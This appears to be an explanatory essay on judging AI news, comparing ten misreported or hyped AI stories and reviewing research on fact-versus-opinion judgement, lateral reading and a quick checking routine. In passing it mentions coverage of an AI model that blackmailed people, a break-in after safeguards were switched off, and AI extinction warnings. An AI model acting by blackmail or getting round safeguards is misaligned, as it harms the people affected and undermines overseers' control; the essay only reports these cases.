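| "95% of AI projects fail", 2025 | MIT NANDA's report | NANDA, critics of AI | Most organisations counted as failures never ran a trial | Critics objected, but Fortune left its figures uncorrected | No |
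| Ten Erdős problems, 2025 | An executive's post | Briefly, OpenAI; then its rivals | Other people had already solved them | A mathematician objected at once, and staff deleted most posts | No |
| Fake news site Acutus, 2026 | A campaign group's investigation | Critics of OpenAI | No proof that OpenAI paid | The super PAC blamed a contractor | AI-written site: yes. OpenAI's money: unproven |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | The companies' own statements | Both companies, news sites | OpenAI had switched off safeguards | OpenAI added details twice | Yes |
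| Extinction warnings, 2026 | An employee's resignation | News outlets, perhaps AI companies | Often, the time frame and whose estimate it was | Hardly any | Insiders' fears: yes. The forecast: unknown |
| "Ten minutes" of AI, 2026 | A paper and a press release | The university, news sites | The test came straight after people lost the assistant | A biologist objected two days later | Partly |
| Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | An employee's note | Anthropic | Sometimes, Claude's part in it | None needed | Yes |

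In half of these cases, the first source had already made the error or exaggeration. The colonel described a test that never took place, and OpenAI's executive said problems were unsolved when they had already been solved. The abstract of "Your Brain on ChatGPT", NANDA's report and the Berkeley paper all claimed more than their data supported. Research on British health news similarly found that press offices often exaggerate before reporters do. Telling journalists to stick to their sources is good advice, but it wouldn't have prevented several of these stories.

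The headlines usually omitted only a few words, such as "fictional", "in the next decade" or "of 54 people". These would have fitted into most of the headlines, or at least into the line below. Reporters didn't need to invent anything, and nearly all the stories included a name that made them seem credible, such as MIT, Berkeley, OpenAI or the US Air Force.

Somebody gained in every case, including those where the story was true, but it wasn't always the side you would expect. NANDA's figure pleased critics of AI even though NANDA was promoting a different kind of AI, and Anthropic got attention both from stories about a model that blackmailed people and from stories about one that proved a theorem.

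The cases differed most in how quickly outsiders could check the claim. Thomas Bloom could reject OpenAI's post at once, and mathematicians confirmed the Riemann proof within about a day, but NANDA kept its data private and its 95% figure continued to spread. Three false claims are too few to show that bad news about AI outlives good news, even though the false good news disappeared fastest.

Hubinger's extinction forecast is different, because if humanity survives to 2036, that won't show that his estimate of more than 10% was wrong.

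## Signals that help a reader, and how well they work

In most of the ten cases, a few missing words misled people, and many readers could have found those words if they had known where to look. Some features of a page help show why somebody wrote it, such as the section label, the byline or a call to action. Others help show how good the evidence is, such as a link to the original study or the size of its sample. Readers need both kinds because they can't judge an article's accuracy from its purpose alone.

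In September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a list of 18 pitfalls in AI journalism, based on more than 50 articles. They criticized pictures of robots, wording borrowed from press releases, sources with a financial interest and failure to mention a system's limits. Most of the list still applies, but it was written for stories that made AI look too good, and several of the biggest stories since have made it look dangerous. AI has also improved. In 2022 it was reasonable to be suspicious of a claim that software had outdone the experts, but a reader who applied that rule in November 2026 would have rejected the Riemann proof.

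### Signs of purpose

A section label shows how the publisher classifies an article. The headline of Kurtz (2026), *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee's viral post*, could belong to a news report, but Fox News files the article under opinion, and its web address includes the word "opinion". Republished articles don't always keep the label. A day later, the Maryland radio station WFMD republished the article on its own site, credited to "Latest & Breaking News on Fox News", at an address that doesn't include "opinion".

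A byline shows that somebody is willing to answer for the text, and it gives readers a name to search for. WFMD used the same generic byline for at least two other Fox columns that week. Readers could tell that David Marcus wrote *Big Tech invented AI doomsday to duck real life problems* (2026) only because Fox had put his name in the headline. A byline can also make a writer sound more neutral than the text is. NewsBusters calls Bonilla a "News Analyst" above a post that begins "The Elitist Media". The named writer may not even be a real person. The "Michael Chen" who wrote to sources for the fake news site Acutus was probably a program.

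A disclosure can reveal an interest that readers would not have guessed, such as that the Platformer columnist's fiancé works at Anthropic. It can also mislead readers into trusting the writer less than one who discloses nothing. A missing disclosure is little evidence that a writer has no such interest, because American law doesn't require one for many paid posts about AI policy.

An instruction to the reader is a fairly clear sign of persuasion. Gainor (2026) has one in its headline, *The AI apocalypse is the media's latest scare campaign. Don't buy it*, and Fox also labels the article as opinion. But some requests are unrelated to the argument. Bode opens his attack on the September coverage by asking for paid subscriptions, which shows how he earns a living rather than what he wants people to think about AI. Instructions can also be good advice, as in a flood warning.

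Loaded words praise or condemn something while seeming only to describe it. Bode calls X "Elon Musk's right wing propaganda website" and puts quotation marks around "AI researcher" when he introduces Coxon, who had trained models at two leading companies. The newsletter Decoding Fox News (2026) titles its summary of a week of the network's programmes "Fox News: Who Cares if AI Kills Us All!" and calls President Trump a "glorious leader".

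Wording like this is good evidence that a writer wants to persuade, but poor evidence that the facts are wrong. Headlines used "rogue" for both a drone attack that never happened and a real break-in. A calm tone doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The page that wrongly attributed "a kind of brain shrinkage" to ChatGPT was calmly written.

Readers need longer to judge how a piece treats opposing arguments, because they have to know which one is strongest. One strong argument against the extinction warnings came out months earlier in PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), where the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that AI companies mislead the public when they warn of catastrophe from their own technology. Answering Newport is harder for a supporter of the warnings than answering Trump's word "hoax". Decoding Fox News chose an easier opponent, Greg Gutfeld, who hosts a comedy show on the network.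 But a short news report may have no room for a debate, and quoting one person from each side can make a fringe opinion look as well supported as a common one.

### Signs of good evidence

The signs of good evidence are harder to fake, but each of them could have misled someone in the cases so far.

| Signal | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the primary source | Readers can compare the claim with the original | The link to the "95%" report led to a form asking for personal details |
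| Test or real event | Whether anything happened outside an experiment | The Hugging Face incident began as a test and became a real break-in |
| Sample and comparison group | How far a result may apply to other people | The "ten minutes" study had 1,222 people and control groups, but couldn't show a lasting effect |
| Independent experts | Someone without a stake has examined the claim | The rivals who mocked OpenAI over the Erdős problems were right, but not independent |
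| Stated uncertainty | The writer knows the limits of the claim | "More than 10%" looks like a measurement, though it was one man's estimate |
| Corrections | The publisher fixes mistakes in public | Three withdrawn manuscripts could make the other 719 look worthless |

The most useful of these signs is probably evidence that outsiders can examine. The three stories whose main claim turned out to be false (the drone attack, NANDA's 95% and the ten Erdős problems) all lacked it. The Berkeley paper behind the "erodes" story was public, and although that didn't prevent exaggeration, it let a critic explain what was wrong within two days.

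Corrections are useful only if readers can see them, but an outlet that marks its corrections can look less reliable than one that changes the text quietly. Techdirt, an opinionated technology site, accuses Fox News of rewriting a story that it had built on AI-generated videos of people who receive food aid. Techdirt says that people who later followed the original link would not have known that the whole premise was fabricated. Techdirt is openly hostile to Fox, calling its staff "loyal state media folks", so readers might want to check this account by comparing the old and new versions in a web archive.

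### How well people do without help

In *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News*, a 2018 Pew Research Center study, Mitchell, Gottfried and colleagues tested whether 5,035 American adults could tell factual statements from opinions. They showed people five factual statements, five opinions and two borderline statements, all about politics or current events. A statement counted as factual if evidence could prove or disprove it, and the researchers told people to ignore whether they thought it was accurate.

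| | All five right | Three or four right | Two or fewer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual statements | 26% | 46% | 28% |
| Opinions | 35% | 43% | 22% |
| Tossing a coin | 3% | 47% | 50% |

Mitchell and colleagues describe the share of adults who got at least three of the five factual statements right as only a little better than random guessing. That is somewhat harsh, because many more people got all five right than would have by guessing. Still, more than a quarter of adults misjudged most of the factual statements.

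People also tended to call a statement factual when it suited their side. For example, 89% of Democrats but only 63% of Republicans correctly classified "President Barack Obama was born in the United States" as a factual statement. More Democrats (37%) than Republicans (17%) wrongly classified as factual the opinion that a $15 minimum wage is "essential for the health of the U.S. economy." People who wrongly classified a factual statement as an opinion mostly disagreed with it.

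In a separate part of the survey, the researchers added the name of a news outlet to some statements. This made little difference, except when the outlet was Fox News. Republicans then classified factual statements correctly 77% of the time and Democrats 69%, compared with about 74% for both groups when no outlet was named.

*Fact-opinion differentiation* reports a second survey, from 2019, that repeated Pew's ten clear-cut statements and added two more. On the ten, respondents were right 64.6% of the time, down from 69.3% in Pew's survey. Across all 12, nearly half of them did no better than chance. One of the new statements was "The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old". Although false, it is a factual statement because evidence can disprove it. Only 26% classified it correctly. The researchers suspect many of the others thought that people who believe this are wrong but entitled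 to their opinion.

People who knew more about civics and current events made fewer random mistakes but about as many partisan ones. So a well-informed reader may be no better than others at noticing that a claim they like about AI is only an opinion.

Both surveys used single sentences about American politics, so they don't measure how well people judge a whole article about AI. The hardest claims to judge in AI news may also be a type the surveys set aside. Mitchell and colleagues treated one prediction about terrorism as borderline because current data can't settle it, and current data can't settle "AI will probably kill everyone" either. "Hubinger puts the chance above 10%" is a factual statement that anyone can check against his post, but headline writers can turn it into a prediction by leaving out his name.

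Advertisements written as articles are even harder to recognise. In 2016 Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed 242 people a news page containing a sponsored article, varying the wording and position of the label. Fewer than one in ten recognised the article as advertising. Labels that said "advertising" or "sponsored" worked better than vaguer ones, and labels in the middle or at the bottom of the page worked better than those at the top, where publishers usually put them. A publisher may therefore meet the legal requirement to disclose an advertisement without informing many readers.

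### Leaving the page

Professional fact-checkers practise lateral reading, which means leaving a page to find out what independent sources say about its publisher and its claim. They rely little on the features of the page itself. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) asked ten fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates to think aloud while they examined live websites.

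One of the sites was minimumwage.com, which argued against higher wages and described its parent, the Employment Policies Institute, as a nonprofit research organisation. Both were in fact the work of a public-relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels. One fact-checker uncovered this in about two minutes:

1. She looked at the article for six seconds, opened the "About" page and found the institute's name.
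2. She opened the institute's site in a new tab. Its description of itself was bland, and she called it "profoundly not helpful".
3. After about half a minute, she searched for the institute's name on Google. She read the short extracts under the results, skipped the first four and chose an entry on the reference site SourceWatch, which called the institute one of several front groups created by a PR firm.
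4. She followed SourceWatch's reference to a story by National Public Radio and used the browser's search function to jump to the right passage. A New York Times reporter had visited the institute and seen no sign that it had an office.
5. Only then did she go back to the article.

Another task involved two medical groups with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which broke away over adoption by same-sex couples, has at most about 500, but its website looks just as official.

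| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for describing the College's site (maximum 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average time before leaving its page, among those who left | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Average score on minimumwage.com, without a hint (maximum 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Share who found the PR firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time to find it, among those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

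Sixty percent of the students thought the breakaway group's site was more reliable. They liked its headings, logo and lack of advertisements. Seven of the ten historians commented on the references at the bottom of the College's article, and several took them as a reason to trust it. But two of the ten references led to Yahoo News blogs and one to an online dictionary.

These results come from 45 people, and the fact-checkers among them do this work for a living. Wineburg and McGrew also chose sites whose appearance hid something about the people behind them, which lateral reading is good at finding. In most of the ten AI cases, searching for the publisher would have reassured readers, because MIT, Berkeley and the Royal Aeronautical Society are all real institutions. Readers needed to look up the claim as well. For Acutus, though, searching for the site's name and the word "funding" would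 have been a good start.

Some people tried to check a site by looking elsewhere, but failed because they didn't know how to search well. One historian typed "minimum wage.com", with a space, and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. Putting the name in quotation marks and adding a phrase like "who is behind" would have helped.

Teachers have had some success with these methods. In 2022 Wineburg and colleagues published a study of 499 high-school students in an American city. Students who practised lateral reading in six 50-minute lessons improved more than those in similar classes without the lessons. The researchers matched the classes rather than choosing them at random, so differences between teachers or schools may explain part of the gain.

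Digital Promise, an education nonprofit, recommends "click restraint" to teachers, which means looking through the search results before opening one. This advice is sound. But fact-checkers were much faster than the others in the tasks above, and Stanford News (2017) called them the "fastest and most accurate" group, while Digital Promise describes them as "slower to reach their conclusions."

### When checking makes things worse

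Searching online can also make people more likely to believe a false story. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*, asked people to judge recent news stories and encouraged some of them to search online first. In one experiment with 3,006 people, those encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate a false story as true, according to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*. The researchers repeated the experiment four times with consistent results.

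The 19% is a relative increase. If 30 out of 100 people would have believed a false story without searching, about 36 would believe it after being encouraged to search. The effect occurred mainly among people whose search engine gave them low-quality results, which Scimex's headline leaves out. Searching also made people more likely to believe true stories from low-quality outlets, so part of the effect may be that finding more pages about a story makes it seem more credible.

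Nieman Lab presents the study as a challenge to the usual advice to open new tabs, and suggests that people find an idea especially convincing when they think they have worked it out themselves. The study is a good reason not to tell people just to "do your own research". It is weaker evidence against lateral reading as fact-checkers practise it, because the participants weren't professional checkers. The fact-checkers searched for the organisation behind a site and were choosy about which results to open.

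The choice of search terms also matters. Searching for the drone story's headline on 1 June 2023 would have turned up many sites repeating it, all based on the same conference summary. Searching for Hamilton's name two days later would probably have turned up the retraction. When a story is only a few hours old and comes from one source, waiting a day can work better than searching.

General advice to be suspicious can also make people doubt true stories. In 2024 Emma Hoes and colleagues published experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all made people less likely to believe true statements as well as false ones. A reader who learns these signals only as reasons for doubt may dismiss a true story, as some people dismissed the Hugging Face break-in. It makes sense to look for reasons to believe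 a story too, such as a victim's own report or evidence that anyone can look at.

Readers increasingly ask a chatbot whether a story is true. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a test in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious problems with sources in 31%. Broadcasters compete with chatbots for their audience, so they stood to gain from a poor result. The models have improved a great deal since then, and error rates could now be much lower. But a reader who asks a chatbot should still open the sources it gives, particularly when the story is about the chatbot's maker.

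### Two texts about the September warnings

The signals are easier to judge in real articles. Stanciuc's report for The Next Web appeared on the morning of 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Ten days later WFMD posted Fox News' *Networks embrace their latest form of panic* (2026), which attacks television's coverage of the extinction warnings. The table compares what a reader sees in each article's opening paragraphs.

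| Signal | Stanciuc, The Next Web | Fox News, on WFMD's site |
|---|---|---|
| Section label | "News" | None above the text |
| Byline | A named reporter | "Latest & Breaking News on Fox News" |
| Loaded words | Few, though the companies' situation is "a trap" | "Eruption of doom", "the big brains" |
| Opposing argument | Explains why researchers who see the danger stay in their jobs | Quotes presenters' most dramatic lines, without the reasons for the warnings |
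| Links | To Coxon's post | To other Fox pages |
| Real event | A resignation and a public reply | Two television broadcasts |
| Stated uncertainty | Calls the 10% a personal estimate | Calls the warnings "Forecasts, not facts" |

Neither text reports a study, so there is no sample to look for. An expert's opinion would have helped in both, but readers first need to know who said what, which they can check in the posts and broadcasts.

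WFMD's readers can quickly find the missing label and byline. A search for the series title, "Broadcast Bias", leads to earlier columns such as *From 'without evidence' to war panic, the media target Trump and America* (Graham, 2026). Fox's own copy of the September column, *Networks embrace their latest form of panic* (Graham, 2026), is in its opinion section. Another search shows that Tim Graham has long worked for the Media Research Center, the conservative group behind NewsBusters. WFMD's readers were therefore reading an opinion article by a professional critic of the networks under a breaking-news byline.

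Graham's column is an opinion article meant to persuade people that the networks "want to scare viewers", and the wording would make this clear even without Fox's label. Stanciuc's article is mainly a news report, but after the quotations she argues that the episode reveals "not hypocrisy but a trap", and that "Nobody believes they can unilaterally stop". Those sentences are interpretation and would fit better in an opinion article, and readers wouldn't expect them under the "News" label.

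Accuracy is a closer call. Stanciuc gets the most important point right: the figure came from Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic. She also quotes both men directly. But she calls Hubinger a "serving executive", which somewhat overstates his role as head of a research area. She dates his reply to "the following day", although it came 83 minutes after Coxon's first post. The date could still be right if midnight passed in her time zone between the two posts. Her claim about what "nobody" believes covers thousands of people and has no source.

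Graham's column is about real broadcasts, and the words it quotes give some support to its complaint about their tone. It probably misdates ABC's programme to 15 September, since Bonilla had already posted about ABC's lead story at 1:11 that morning. It also quotes ABC misattributing the 10% estimate without pointing out the mistake, perhaps because Graham was writing about fear rather than accuracy. The broadcasts alone can't prove the claim that the networks want to scare people, because it is about motive.

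A reader who judged the two texts only by their purpose would trust Stanciuc's "trap" too much and might wrongly assume that Graham made up the quotations. The column is the less reliable guide to the warnings, mainly because it gives so little of the reasoning behind them, though most of its checkable statements are accurate.

### A routine

Few people will do all of this for every story. Wineburg and McGrew cite research by Microsoft in which people spent 70 seconds or less on 80% of the web pages they visited. The first step below is enough for a story that a reader won't share or act on.

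A reader can check the section label, byline and date in ten seconds. The reader can then ask who is making the claim, and whether the event happened or was part of a test. If the headline doesn't make this clear, the first sentence often does, as in the BBC's story about blackmail.

In two minutes, a reader can search in a new tab for the publisher or author, adding "funding" or "who is behind" if the name is unfamiliar, and then search for the claim together with the person or institution it came from, rather than the exact words of the headline. It helps to look over the results before opening one and to find an outlet that did its own reporting, because ten articles based on the same press release are still one source.

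Readers can open the original paper, post or report and search it for the number in the headline in ten minutes. They can then check what the researchers counted, how many people or trials there were, and what they compared them with. With NANDA's report, this would have shown that most of the "failures" had never tried a pilot. The next step is to look for a critic who has read the original, and for any correction. If the publisher won't release the evidence, a careful reader will treat the claim as unconfirmed, however respectable its source.

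For a forecast like Hubinger's, ten minutes will establish who made it, what period it covers and which arguments support it.
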